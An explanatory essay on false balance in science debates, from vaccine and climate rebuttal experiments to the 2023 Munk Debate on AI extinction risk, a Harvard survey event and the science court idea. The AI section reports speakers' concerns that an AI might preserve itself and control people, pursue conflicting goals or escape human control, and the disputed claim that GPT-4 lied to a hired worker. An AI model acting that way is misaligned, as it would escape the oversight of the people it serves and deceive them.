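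Perceived consensus can affect what people want done. *The gateway (mis)belief model* found in two experiments that misinformation about climate change lowered perceived consensus and, through it, support for public action. But Sander van der Linden, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the effects on people's other beliefs were less predictable than when people learned about a consensus (*New evidence for the gateway misbelief model*).

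Debates can also make experts look more united. *To debate or not debate?* (Morin, 2018) starts from Bill Nye's 2014 debate with the creationist Ken Ham, which nearly 750,000 people streamed. For the experiment, Morin gave 208 American students part of a transcript from a different debate, either an Intelligence Squared debate on GM food or evolution, or a CNN debate on climate change.

After reading about GM food, students rated it as safer (4.5 on a seven-point scale, up from 4.1) and were more certain that scientists considered it safe (5.0, up from 4.5). The evolution debate made students more certain that scientists agreed but did not change their own belief. The climate debate had no significant effect on either measure. Morin suggests that students' views on GM food were easier to change because the topic was less tied to politics and religion.

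But he had added a sentence stating the scientific consensus to every transcript, so no group read a debate without it. That sentence may account for most of the result, as Imundo's results would suggest. Real debates rarely include an undisputed statement of what experts think, and an opponent would probably challenge one.

### What happens when someone answers back?

Even if an audience misjudges the experts, a good reply might limit the damage. Schmid and Betsch tested this in six online experiments with 1,773 people in Germany and the United States (*Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions*, 2019). Participants heard or read a discussion with a "science denier", the researchers' term for someone who accepts evidence only if it confirms what they already believe. Five experiments were about a vaccine for an invented disease, dysomeria, and one was about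 climate change.

In one version, a Mr Miller argues that nobody should be expected to take a vaccine that is not 100% safe. Depending on the group, an advocate for science is absent or replies in one of three ways:

- **Topic rebuttal** gives the facts. The advocate explains that inspectors check every batch and that the disease is much more dangerous than the vaccine.
- **Technique rebuttal** exposes the flaw in the argument. The advocate points out that Miller is asking for the impossible, since not even aspirin is 100% safe.
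- **A combined rebuttal** does both.

Deniers' other common techniques include citing fake experts, alleging conspiracies and cherry-picking evidence. The researchers measured participants' attitudes to vaccination or climate action, and their intention to act, before and after the discussion. The table gives the combined results in standard deviations. A positive number means the reply protected people from the denier's influence.

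| Effect | Attitude | Intention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The discussion as a whole | −0.32 | −0.21 |
| Having an advocate present rather than absent | +0.49 | +0.57 |
| Topic rebuttal | +0.21 | +0.33 |
| Technique rebuttal | +0.31 | +0.31 |
| Combining both rather than using one | +0.14 (not significant) | +0.09 (not significant) |

If the changes roughly followed a bell curve, the average person who heard a reply kept more of their intention to act than about 72% of those who heard the denier without a reply. Rebuttals also didn't backfire among people who might have resented them. In the American samples, each kind of reply made a difference of about 14 points out of 100 for conservatives and 5 to 7 points for liberals, mainly because the denier had influenced conservatives more. The researchers treat these subgroup results as only suggestive.

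An advocate's replies usually reduced the damage but did not remove it. In five of the six experiments, people tended to be less favourable to vaccination or climate action after the discussion, even when an advocate took part. This supports the claim that a weaker position can gain support from a debate it loses. It does not show that equal time was the cause, because participants had only just heard of the vaccine, and any new argument against it might have worried them.

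*Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) came closer to separating the two. In three laboratory experiments, 887 students watched a mock television discussion about dysomeria. The panel had either three advocates and three deniers or five advocates and one denier. In two experiments, only one denier and at most one advocate spoke. In the third, the whole panel could speak, with the same arguments divided among them.

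Outnumbering the denier did not help. The first and smallest experiment tentatively suggested that it might help when an advocate replied, but the two larger experiments showed no such effect. About 80% of students in the larger experiments correctly remembered the number of advocates, so most had noticed it.

This result complicates the argument against sharing a stage. If people judge a position by how many panelists support it, a five-to-one panel should have limited the damage. The researchers asked about the vaccine rather than about expert agreement, so students might have recognised the majority view without giving it much weight. Still, what the denier said seems to have mattered more than the number of people on each side.

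Warning students about false balance helped a little. Some read a general explanation of it before watching the discussion and had to decide for themselves whether it applied. In both experiments that tested this, their intention to get vaccinated and their confidence in the vaccine fell less than without the warning. Rebuttal had a larger effect, accounting for about 8% and 13% of the otherwise unexplained variation in intention, compared with 4% and 2% for the warning.

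The researchers found no sign that the warning worked better for the evenly split panel, so it may have made students warier in general rather than correcting a mistake about how much support each side had. Some students may also have given the answers they thought the experimenters wanted. Greater wariness of dissenters would presumably extend to those who turn out to be right.

A losing speaker might also benefit just because people have heard their claims. Rapp argues in Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change makes it harder* that people tend to believe what they can easily recall, so they give weight to a false claim when they hear it again. Media Bias/Fact Check's *The Hidden Power of Repetition* (2024) describes an experiment in which repetition made sceptical claims seem truer to 172 people, most of whom accepted climate science. Repetition had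 the same effect on accurate claims, which a debate also repeats.

More recent work has found less harm. In *Effects of a Video of Science Rejection by a Social Media Influencer*, a randomised trial from 2025, people who watched the video rated the influencer less favourably than a control group did, but their trust in scientists was no lower. The type of user comment, whether facts, attacks or a mixture, made no difference. Perhaps a speaker who rejects science this openly puts most people off even without a rebuttal. The format of a reply may still matter, since *How do you argue with a science denial meme?*, also from 2025, suggests that answering an anti-evolution meme with another meme may be counterproductive.

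### Should an expert refuse to appear?

An expert who agrees to a debate may make an opponent look more credible, but declining may leave the opponent unanswered, which was the worst outcome in Schmid and Betsch's experiments. They advise declining only if that would get the debate cancelled.

Debating a risk often doesn't make it look more credible. In 2018, BBC Radio Cambridgeshire invited the Green Party campaigner Rupert Read to debate a climate change denier on whether climate change was real. Read refused and publicly criticised the BBC. The programme went ahead with a virologist in his place.

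Whether an expert should refuse to debate depends on how likely a refusal is to stop the event and how many more people would watch if the expert took part. Suppose, for illustration, that a speaker who opposes vaccination would lower the audience's support for it by 10 points if unanswered and by 5 if the expert replied. If the audience would be the same size either way, refusing is better only if it has more than a 50% chance of stopping the event. If the expert is famous enough to double the audience, taking part would do as much total harm as leaving the speaker unanswered, so any chance of cancellation would favour refusing. Refusing also does less harm if a competent replacement takes part.

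This calculation leaves out people who don't watch the debate. They may hear only that a well-known scientist thought the other side worth debating, and the case for refusing to debate rests largely on how that news affects them. The experiments can't show how large this effect is, because they tested people who read, heard or watched the arguments.

Nye's debate with Ham illustrates the difficulty. Ham said that his only other public debate had been in 1990, so biologists' refusals may well have kept him off the stage, but they had not stopped creationists from opening a museum. Cornell Alumni Magazine reports that the museum's doctrine received more scrutiny after the debate, and that the biologist Jerry Coyne, who had questioned Nye's decision to take part, thought Nye had won. National Geographic's *Bill Nye and Ken Ham Debated Creationism* quotes a sceptic who doubted that the event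 would change anything. Both could be right, since a debate can draw scrutiny to a doctrine and win praise for its critic without changing people's minds.

### When is equal time fair?

Presenting both sides equally is accurate when experts are divided. The comments Koehler showed people barely distorted their view of the minimum wage question, because one economist on each side represented the panel reasonably well. Schmid and colleagues say that balance reduces bias only if both positions have equal evidence. Taken literally, this would rule out almost every debate, because the evidence is rarely exactly equal.

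An organiser could instead calculate how often a random draw of two experts would produce the planned line-up. Among Koehler's economists, a draw would pair a supporter with an opponent of the minimum wage statement about 27% of the time (2 × 0.38 × 0.36), but only about 4% of the time for the carbon tax (2 × 0.93 × 0.02). The maximum is 50%, when experts are evenly split and nobody is undecided. There is no obvious cut-off, but at 4% the organiser should at least tell the audience how unusual the pairing is, and probably choose another format.

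A survey of scientists can justify refusing an even debate only if it covers the question being debated. Morin cites a finding that 88% of scientists consider GM food safe to eat. That would be a good reason not to stage an even debate on whether GM food is poisonous, but it has little bearing on the 2014 motion on GM food, which Mellon opposed mainly for reasons other than safety. Similarly, a count of scientists who accept human-caused warming would not have settled whether it was a "crisis", the word at issue in the 2007 climate debate.

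Organisers should also ask what the experts' agreement is based on. Agreement based on thousands of measurements deserves more deference than a shared hunch, and a question that few people have studied may look settled only because nobody has challenged the usual answer. Organisers could ask experts to give a range for the probability of harm and to name the evidence that would change it. If most of the ranges are very wide, even a well-matched pair of confident speakers would mislead the audience, because nobody knows how likely the harm is. It can be hard to decide who counts as an expert on a new technology, because the people who know most about it may be building it, as in surveys of AI researchers.

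### Why open questions may be different

The experiments on vaccines and climate change treated any move away from the scientific consensus as damage, which is reasonable when the consensus is well supported. On an open question, the same move could be a correction, so researchers would need another way to tell whether the audience had become better or worse informed.

The remedies may not work for disputed risks either. Stating the consensus only helps if there is one. Technique rebuttal works by showing that an argument is bad, but in a real dispute the argument may be a good one. It's unreasonable to demand that a vaccine be 100% safe, for example, but it may be reasonable to demand strong evidence that a new kind of reactor won't melt down. An advocate who called both demands "impossible expectations" might persuade an audience to dismiss the reasonable one.

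Minority opinions also matter more when the possible harm is severe. Suppose 90 of 100 experts put the yearly chance of a serious accident at 1 in 10,000, and the other ten put it at 1 in 100. If all of them deserve equal weight, the average estimate is about 1 in 900. Someone who accepted the majority view would underestimate this by a factor of 11. Someone who watched one expert from each camp and weighted them equally would estimate about 1 in 200, which is more than four times too high. Equal time would exaggerate the minority's support, but in this example leaving the minority out would produce a larger error.

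## What have public debates about AI and human extinction changed?

Experts disagree widely about whether AI could cause human extinction, so giving both sides equal time is easier to defend than it would be in a debate about vaccines. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. This is roughly what people in the field mean by existential risk. The median answer from 1,321 researchers was 5%, but the mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given far higher figures.

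### Who won the Munk Debate?

The best-known debate on the subject took place in Toronto on 22 June 2023, as part of the Munk Debates series. The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Yoshua Bengio argued for it with Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued against it with Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI at the Santa Fe Institute. Bengio and LeCun had shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks. The Hub, a Canadian news site, published interviews beforehand in which all four speakers explained their cases.

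Tegmark described three ways that AI could wipe people out. An AI might pursue a goal that conflicts with human interests, just as people have driven species extinct by clearing rainforest for money. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible might get hold of a system that obeys its owner. Or companies, armies and governments that let AI make their decisions might outcompete the rest until people were neither needed nor in control, even if nobody intended any harm.

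Bengio also worried about misuse, and that a capable AI might try to preserve itself and control its surroundings, including people, without being asked to, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if you survive. He did not think GPT-4 was dangerous by itself, and he did not know whether smarter systems were three or 30 years away, but he wanted work on this technical problem to start immediately.

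LeCun thought that making AI safe was an ordinary engineering problem. He compared it to the turbojet, which nobody could have made safe in 1930 because nobody had built one yet. He expected engineers to make AI smarter gradually, test it in isolation and give it no desire to dominate, a drive he thought evolution had given to baboons but not to orangutans. If they could not make it safe, they would not build it. He thought bad people would have powerful AI, but that good people would have more powerful AI because they were more numerous and better funded.

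Mitchell thought current systems were tools without desires, and that people were projecting minds onto them. Her example was a widely reported story that GPT-4 had hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out bots) and lied to the worker. She found that a human had suggested hiring someone and done all the typing. She expected AI to magnify disinformation and bias, but thought society had too many layers of protection for such harms to become existential.

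The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, also asked the debaters which opposing argument they took most seriously. Mitchell chose the misuse of AI by bad actors. LeCun said that systems like ChatGPT were "intrinsically unsafe", and that anyone who expected scaling alone to bring them to human-level intelligence had reason to worry. He did not expect this, and bet that such systems would disappear within five years. His confidence therefore depended partly on a forecast about which technology would succeed. The five years have not passed, but GPT-5 and Claude 4, which Kestin and Soares list among later releases, are still language models.

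Before the Munk Debate on AI, 67% of the audience voted for the motion and 33% against, and 92% said they might change their minds. Accounts of the vote afterwards differ. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a three-point swing to the opponents, which would make the final result 64% to 36%. Global Nerdy's *The Munk Debate on AI R&D* reports a four-point swing. A six-point swing, with a final result of 61% to 39%, has also circulated.

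Which figure is right probably doesn't matter much. The voting system apparently broke down at the end, and the organisers collected the second vote by email. The number of replies is unclear. If supporters of the motion were 12% less likely to reply than opponents, support would have fallen from 67% to 64% without anyone changing their mind. To produce the six-point swing in the same way, supporters would have to be 23% less likely to reply. Chance could also have affected the result. If only 500 people replied, an error of two points in either direction would be unremarkable.

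Munk Debates (2023) also misdescribed its own result when it announced that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions. Three points was the net swing in the vote. Even if everyone voted both before and after the debate, anywhere from 3% to 69% of them could have changed sides.

Both sides could claim success. LeCun and Mitchell won under the rules of the series, while Bengio and Tegmark kept the support of nearly two-thirds of the audience after two prominent critics had attacked their claim. Bengio and Tegmark already had that majority before the debate began, so the debate didn't create it.

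An earlier debate on a different question moved its audience much further. In 2016, Intelligence Squared US debated the motion "Don't trust the promise of artificial intelligence" in New York, the same week that Google DeepMind's AlphaGo was beating the Go champion Lee Sedol. Support rose from 30% to 59% and opposition fell from 41% to 30%, according to Open to Debate. If the same people voted both times, at least 11% of them stopped opposing the motion. One of them was the reporter who wrote Vice's *How to turn people cynical about artificial intelligence*. In the online vote, 60% opposed the motion, but only 144 people took part.

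According to Scientific American's *Is Artificial Intelligence Being Oversold?*, the debate was basically about whether AI was being oversold. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist on the winning side, thought people had built a kind of religion around AI and overlooked how much it relied on human data. Martine Rothblatt, on the losing side, promised that AI would replicate the human mind. Distrusting AI in this debate meant expecting less from it than its enthusiasts did, not believing that it would soon become dangerously powerful. This skepticism is closer to Mitchell's position in 2023 than to Tegmark's.

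### What do the two sides disagree about?

Some of the disagreement in Toronto was about what the motion meant. LeCun included future safety work in his forecast, so he saw little danger. Bengio and Tegmark wanted people to recognise the danger so that they would do the safety work. Suppose two people agree that advanced AI would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody worked on safety, and that safety work will reduce the chance to 1%. One could vote for the motion because of the 20% and the other against it because of the 1%, even though they make the same forecast.

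The motion also set no date, so Mitchell and Bengio could both be right. Mitchell said she could not possibly predict AI 500 years ahead, and based her case on what systems could do now or in the near future. Bengio said he would worry even if smarter systems were 20 years away. As in the 2007 climate debate, votes could also reflect people's priorities or their views on policy, since Mitchell considered talk of extinction a distraction from more immediate harms and Tegmark was calling for a pause in development.

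The two sides do disagree about facts, though. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used several language models to split arguments about AI by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises and sort these into five types: current facts, forecasts, claims about cause and effect, definitions and values. They then compared optimists' arguments with pessimists', including those of people who had never met.

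The two sides' conclusions about existential risk contradicted each other in 82% of 9,182 pairs, compared with 37% for AI's effect on jobs and 26% for its effect on human relationships. The disagreements about existential risk came mainly from forecasts and causal claims, and rarely from current facts. Values and definitions played a larger role in the dispute about relationships than in the other two. One speaker in that dispute accepted that AI companions reduced measured loneliness but questioned whether this was the kind of good that mattered.

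LeCun, one of the guests, expected people to have AI assistants that would block manipulative AI much as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and he pointed out that countermeasures had always followed technological breakthroughs. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligent AI to a perpetual motion machine. He argued that such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more, with no second chance after a failure. Both men treated extinction as unacceptable and agreed about the current state of the technology, but they disagreed about how fast AI would improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

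This analysis's conclusion about values is weaker because speakers left 43% of their value premises unstated, and the language models had to infer them. Two people checked the models' work for a sample of 30 speakers, but the models could still have made opponents look more alike than they are by attributing the usual values to both sides. The podcast also favours scientific and technical arguments. Still, the result fits the Toronto debate, where nobody argued that extinction would be acceptable.

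If the dispute is mainly about forecasts, an evening's debate is badly suited to settling it. The audience could check Mitchell's account of the CAPTCHA story, but not whether people will be able to recover from the failures of a system that doesn't exist yet. Longer debate may not settle it either. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records on short-term questions, put it at 0.38%. It also reports that extensive debate between the two groups produced little convergence.

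### Did an hour at Harvard change people's estimates?

The most detailed evidence on audiences comes from a book event at Harvard University on 11 March 2026. The speaker was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that sufficiently advanced AI would cause human extinction. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then spent 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, and 13 minutes answering the audience. Kestin raised counterarguments, including that language models might be easier to make safe than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human data and so may be better at interpreting human goals.

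Kestin and Soares measured opinion much better than most debate organisers do, although their event was not a staged debate because nobody argued the other side. They asked attendees for a probability instead of a vote on a motion, and matched each person's answers from before and after the event. They also told attendees to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which removed some of the ambiguity that affected the Munk vote.

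About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys, each time choosing one of seven ranges from under 5% to above 95%. The mean estimate, calculated from the midpoints of these ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, but this overstates the change, because 61% of people chose the same range both times. Of the other 35, 29 went up and six went down.

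| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Stayed the same | Went down | Mean change (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

The last row includes one person who had heard nothing about the subject. Before the event, people's estimates were not significantly related to how familiar they were with the arguments. Afterwards, people who were less familiar with the arguments tended to give higher estimates.

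People also became more confident in their estimates. The share who were "very" or "completely" confident rose from 17% to 28%, and newcomers gained the most confidence. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign that people had really updated their beliefs. They may be right, but researchers are divided on the question, and greater confidence after an hour with one advocate isn't obviously an improvement for a newcomer.

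Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for the overall rise. This needs some explanation, because it could easily pass for the odds that the event persuaded people. It compares two explanations of the 35 changed answers. The null hypothesis is that each change was equally likely to be up or down, like the toss of a fair coin. The alternative is that the chance of going up was 29/35, exactly the proportion that occurred. The ratio is therefore:

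(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,700

Choosing the alternative after seeing the data overstates the evidence for it, because the chosen value is the one that fits best. A more cautious method averages over every possible chance that a changed answer goes up, from 0 to 1, with equal weight. This reduces the ratio to about 590:1. Among people with little familiarity, all nine changes were upward, and the ratio falls from 512:1 to about 51:1. Both ratios are still strong evidence that answers tended to rise. Only two experts changed their answers, and their ratio falls from 4:1 to 1.3:1, which is almost no evidence that experts tend to lower their answers.

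None of the ten experts went up, which is more striking but could also be luck. If each had been as likely to go up as someone who had heard "a great deal", there would still have been about an 8% chance that none did.

A likelihood ratio cannot show why the answers rose. The study had no control group, and both people who wrote it had been on stage. Although the survey was anonymous, some people may have felt after listening to Soares that they were expected to give a higher number. The organisers asked about prior familiarity only at the end, so people whose views had just changed may have remembered knowing less than they did. The audience was also unusual. Its median estimate before the event was ten times that of the AI researchers in 2023, though only the audience was asked to assume unimpeded development.

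A survey experiment by the research group AI Impacts, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, found much smaller changes among ordinary Americans. It consisted of four polls with about 570 participants, 500 of them in the main one. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of 11 short arguments, and then gave a second estimate. In the main poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. Estimates rose by about 1.3 percentage points on average. By Kestin and Soares's method, that split would give a ratio of only about 6 to 1, even though the sample was much larger.

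One of the 11 arguments was a control, consisting only of the claim that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It was the third worst at raising estimates, but participants rated it the third most compelling. Some of the changes in estimates in this poll were therefore probably noise, and some of those at Harvard may have been too. An argument based on experts' opinions was the worst at raising estimates. This may be reasonable, because it included 5% as an example of what experts believed, while the median participant had started at 11%.

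Counterarguments seem to matter more than the choice of argument. In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. The public events fit this pattern. The Munk audience heard two determined opponents and moved slightly against the risk claim, if it moved at all. At Harvard, Soares could answer every objection, and estimates rose. This evidence is only suggestive because the audiences and questions were so different, but if the pattern holds, the format of an event can determine which way opinions move.

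### Did the debates make the concern respectable?

Extinction from AI became a much more legitimate concern in 2023. On 30 May, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with LeCun. *Big bang, low bar* recounts how the question also reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament before the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November.

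The Munk Debate came three weeks after the statement and more than four months before the summit. It may have helped people take the concern more seriously, but most of the evidence suggests that it was more a result of that change than a cause. Two-thirds of the audience already agreed with the motion when they arrived. Tegmark told The Hub before the debate that he had become more hopeful because so many prominent scientists and company chiefs had acknowledged the danger.

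The AI researcher Stuart Russell had already debated Mitchell on the Munk Debates podcast in February 2021, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021). The motion called the quest for true AI "one of the great existential risks of our time". The company chiefs signed their statement more than two years later. The podcast was a smaller event than the debate in a sold-out hall, but it gave the concern equal time in a respected series, and this evidently was not enough to prompt such a statement sooner.

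The main change in between was in the technology. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. Bengio told The Hub that recent advances had changed his mind about the danger of superhuman AI. LeCun said Hinton had realised only two or three months earlier that human-level AI might be 20 years away instead of 50 or 100. If these accounts are right, the two most prominent converts changed their minds because of what AI could do, and their views became news only afterwards.

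No one can calculate the debate's share of the effect. Bengio signed the statement and spoke in the debate, and Tegmark had helped lead a call for a pause that spring. Anyone who began to take extinction seriously in the summer of 2023 could have been responding to the debate, to either man's other campaigning, to the company chiefs or to their own experience of using GPT-4.

The concern gained standing, but there is little sign that experts' estimates changed. The median probability researchers gave in the 2023 survey was 5%, the same as in an earlier survey, published in 2018, that Hoes and Gilardi (2025) cite in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The questions and samples differed, and averages can hide individual changes of mind like Bengio's. But if official attention had followed the typical researcher's estimate, it would have come years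 earlier.

It is harder to tell whether public opinion has changed. In a July 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the wording of the Center for AI Safety's statement. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed in a 2024 survey, compared with 93% of the people at Soares's event before he had spoken. These groups are too different to show a trend. People also find it easy to agree that something should be a priority when they don't have to say what should rank below it.

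In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found few signs of deeper public interest. In various polls between 2023 and 2025, around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI, with no clear upward trend. When people ranked problems, AI came below war, climate change and unemployment. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low despite the 2023 statement and the Bletchley summit. The researchers also tested messages on 1,063 people, and extinction was the least effective theme in every demographic group. The most effective themes were risks to jobs and children.

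Trippenbach and colleagues wanted a message that would mobilise the public, and did not measure whether people believed the risk was real. Someone can think extinction is possible and still find unemployment a better reason to write to their representative. The results still suggest that concern about extinction gained far more acceptance among governments than among the public. They also make it unlikely that debates won official attention by first creating public demand for it.

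### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some critics think that concern about extinction has gained standing at the expense of other worries about AI. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that described "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" as unconstructive and called for serious discussion of actual risks instead. These critics usually worry about biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. Some add that talk of extinction serves AI companies. Mitchell told The Hub that it was "great marketing" to say your system was powerful enough to destroy humanity.

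If the critics are right, even a debate that changed nobody's estimate could do harm by taking attention from other problems that need it. Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this claim in three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and the UK. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated various outcomes of AI.

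The items about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The items did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. People considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, regardless of which items they had read.

In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After the researchers adjusted for the many hypotheses they were testing, this drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. This result is compatible with a drop of up to about 0.2 points, but not 0.42. If reading about extinction does distract people from immediate harms, the effect is probably small.

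This is a good answer to the claim that people have a fixed amount of worry, but critics are also concerned about institutions. Although a reader can worry about deepfakes and extinction at the same time, a newspaper has only one front page, and a minister who spends two days at a summit on catastrophic risks can't spend them on biased hiring software. Hoes and Gilardi measured people's opinions just after they had read a few headlines, not what editors printed or governments funded. Testing whether the debate diverted institutions' attention would require tracking a limited resource, such as research grants or hours of parliamentary time, from before 2023 onwards.

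## Can a court-like hearing settle the facts?

Kantrowitz proposed a science court in which scientists would have decided disputed facts and had to publish their reasons, whereas the audience at a staged debate decides within minutes and gives no reasons. In 1976 both candidates for US president endorsed the principle, and by January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific societies had backed an experiment. Nobody ran the full procedure, but officials and researchers tried parts of it, and Britain and West Germany held nuclear hearings that resembled it in some respects. These trials and hearings provide some evidence of what such a court could have achieved.

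### How the court would have worked

Kantrowitz proposed the idea to Congress and in *Science* in 1967. He worried about decisions that have both a scientific part and a moral or political part, and that cannot wait for scientists to agree. He wanted to separate the two parts, keep judges apart from advocates, and publish the results. According to Jurs, he added cross-examination in 1975. Mazur, who was studying disputes between experts about nuclear power and fluoridation, had meanwhile arrived at much the same plan, and the two men began working together.

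In 1976 a task force set up by President Gerald Ford's administration, with Kantrowitz as its chair, published a detailed procedure:

1. The organisers choose a policy issue on which experts dispute the facts, and turn it into factual questions.
2. Interested groups apply to argue each side. The court chooses among them much as a government agency chooses contractors.
3. The organisers appoint judges who are established scientists in neighbouring fields and have no stake in the dispute. A referee, also a scientist but with a lawyer's advice, keeps order.
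4. Each side submits its factual claims. Any claim that the other side accepts goes straight onto a list of agreed facts.
5. The two sides argue about the remaining claims in public and cross-examine each other.
6. The judges publish the agreed facts, their rulings on the disputed ones, and the questions that nobody can answer on the existing evidence. They may suggest research but not policy.
7. A ruling stands only until someone produces new evidence.

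The task force said it had "no illusions that this procedure will arrive at the truth" (Field, 2000, *Pursuing Transparency through Science Courts*). It hoped to give officials a technical basis they could defend when they had to decide soon. Kantrowitz also wanted a new rule of conduct under which any scientist who spoke publicly about facts bearing on policy should be ready to answer questions from expert opponents.

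Kantrowitz (1995) argued in *The Separation of Facts and Values* that this kind of testing matters most for fears. People find out which of their hopes were false by acting on them. When they act on a fear, they often restrict the activity that would have tested it, so untested fears accumulate. This is a good reason to examine a risk claim closely before banning something, but a weaker reason to dismiss the claim, because testing some fears directly, such as the fear of a reactor accident, would mean risking the harm itself.

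### Can opponents agree on what they disagree about?

The fourth step requires experts who may detest each other to cooperate. Mazur was not sure they would write down testable claims, because vague claims are safer to defend. For example, one opponent of supersonic aircraft wanted a science court to consider whether their exhaust would reduce the ozone layer by "up to" 20%, so any reduction at all would have proved him right.

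Mazur also imagined someone claiming that five gallons of apple juice a year harms people. Judges could not rule out every possible illness, so they would have to report that they could not reject the claim. Readers might then start to worry about apple juice.

He tested this step on the dispute over high-voltage lines in New York State, and later wrote up the results with two of the participants, Marino and Becker, in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*. Andrew Marino and Robert Becker worked at a veterans' hospital in Syracuse and thought the lines' electromagnetic fields were dangerous. Mazur, acting as referee, asked them and four experts on the other side for lists of disputed facts. Only Marino and Becker sent one. It made three claims:

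- Fields of this kind can cause biological effects in people.
- The fields around the lines are likely to do so.
- Nobody can show that any such effect is harmless.

Most of the other experts objected that this was untestable. Almost anything is a "biological effect", "likely" has no clear threshold, and to refute the first and third claims they would have had to prove that something did not exist.

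Marino and Becker tried again with a second list. It stated that people exposed for as little as five years to the field of a specified 765-kilovolt line would be more likely to differ from unexposed people in growth, biological stress, heart and nervous system function, and behaviour. They gave 18 examples of what to measure, from height and blood pressure to short-term memory. A researcher could now test, and possibly disprove, these claims by comparing exposed and unexposed people.

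Even this version left much to argue about. One of the opposing experts pointed out that the measurements were only examples, so if none of them differed, Marino and Becker could always propose more. He wanted a complete list and a stated field strength. The judges would also have needed a rule for combining the results, because both sides could have accepted the data and still disagreed about whether a single significant difference meant anything. If the lines were harmless and a researcher tested all 18 measurements at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 60% (1 − 0.95¹⁸), assuming the tests were independent.

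The exchange clearly resolved one point. Marino and Becker had believed that one opponent considered biological effects from weak fields impossible, but he told Mazur that he did not. Two other experts found the second list specific enough to say they disagreed with it. This result is more modest than Mazur later suggested when he wrote that relatively few scientific disagreements remained at the end of his trials. The experts understood each other better, but there is little sign that their estimates of the danger changed.

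The experts who defended the lines then refused to take part in a hearing. Marino and Becker quote one who feared that a hearing would give Marino's arguments undeserved scientific credibility. Another worried that an untried court might contradict the National Academy of Sciences. Biologists give much the same reasons for not debating creationists, but the reasons are less convincing here because the experts were defending a claim about long-term exposure that nobody had yet tested in the way the second list required.

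### Why Minnesota never got its court

The best chance of a full trial came in another power line dispute. In 1973 two electricity cooperatives announced a 172-mile line across western Minnesota. Federal agencies would not let it follow interstate highways because it would be ugly, and state agencies kept it out of wildlife areas, so the cooperatives proposed to run it diagonally across farmers' fields, according to Physics Today's *DOE uses science-court concept; Minnesota does not* (1978).

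Governor Rudy Perpich's staff found that farmers wanted more compensation, doubted that the cooperatives had followed the law, and feared for their health. The staff thought existing institutions could handle the first two complaints. In March 1977 Perpich proposed a science court for the health concerns, and the Ford Foundation and the National Science Foundation were willing to help pay for it.

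The protesters' newsletter encouraged a science court evaluation in December 1977, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Power Line Controversy*. But the protesters wanted the court also to consider whether anyone needed the line, where else it could go, how it would affect farming, and the use of compulsory purchase. They also wanted the governor to be the judge instead of scientists. Perpich rejected both demands in the spring of 1978, and the court never met.

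The physicist Barry Casper and the political scientist Paul Wellstone interviewed the farmers and concluded that their main grievance had always been losing their land without their consent, to meet a need they doubted, rather than any danger to health. The farmers had raised the health issue because environmental impact statements and similar procedures steered them toward it, and because an uncertain danger was useful for recruiting protesters.

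If this is right, the farmers had good reason to refuse the court that Perpich offered. A finding that the line was harmless would have taken away their best organising issue and left their real grievance unaddressed. The problem was that whoever chose the factual question also decided whose complaint the court would hear, since nobody in Minnesota had much trouble telling a factual question from a political one.

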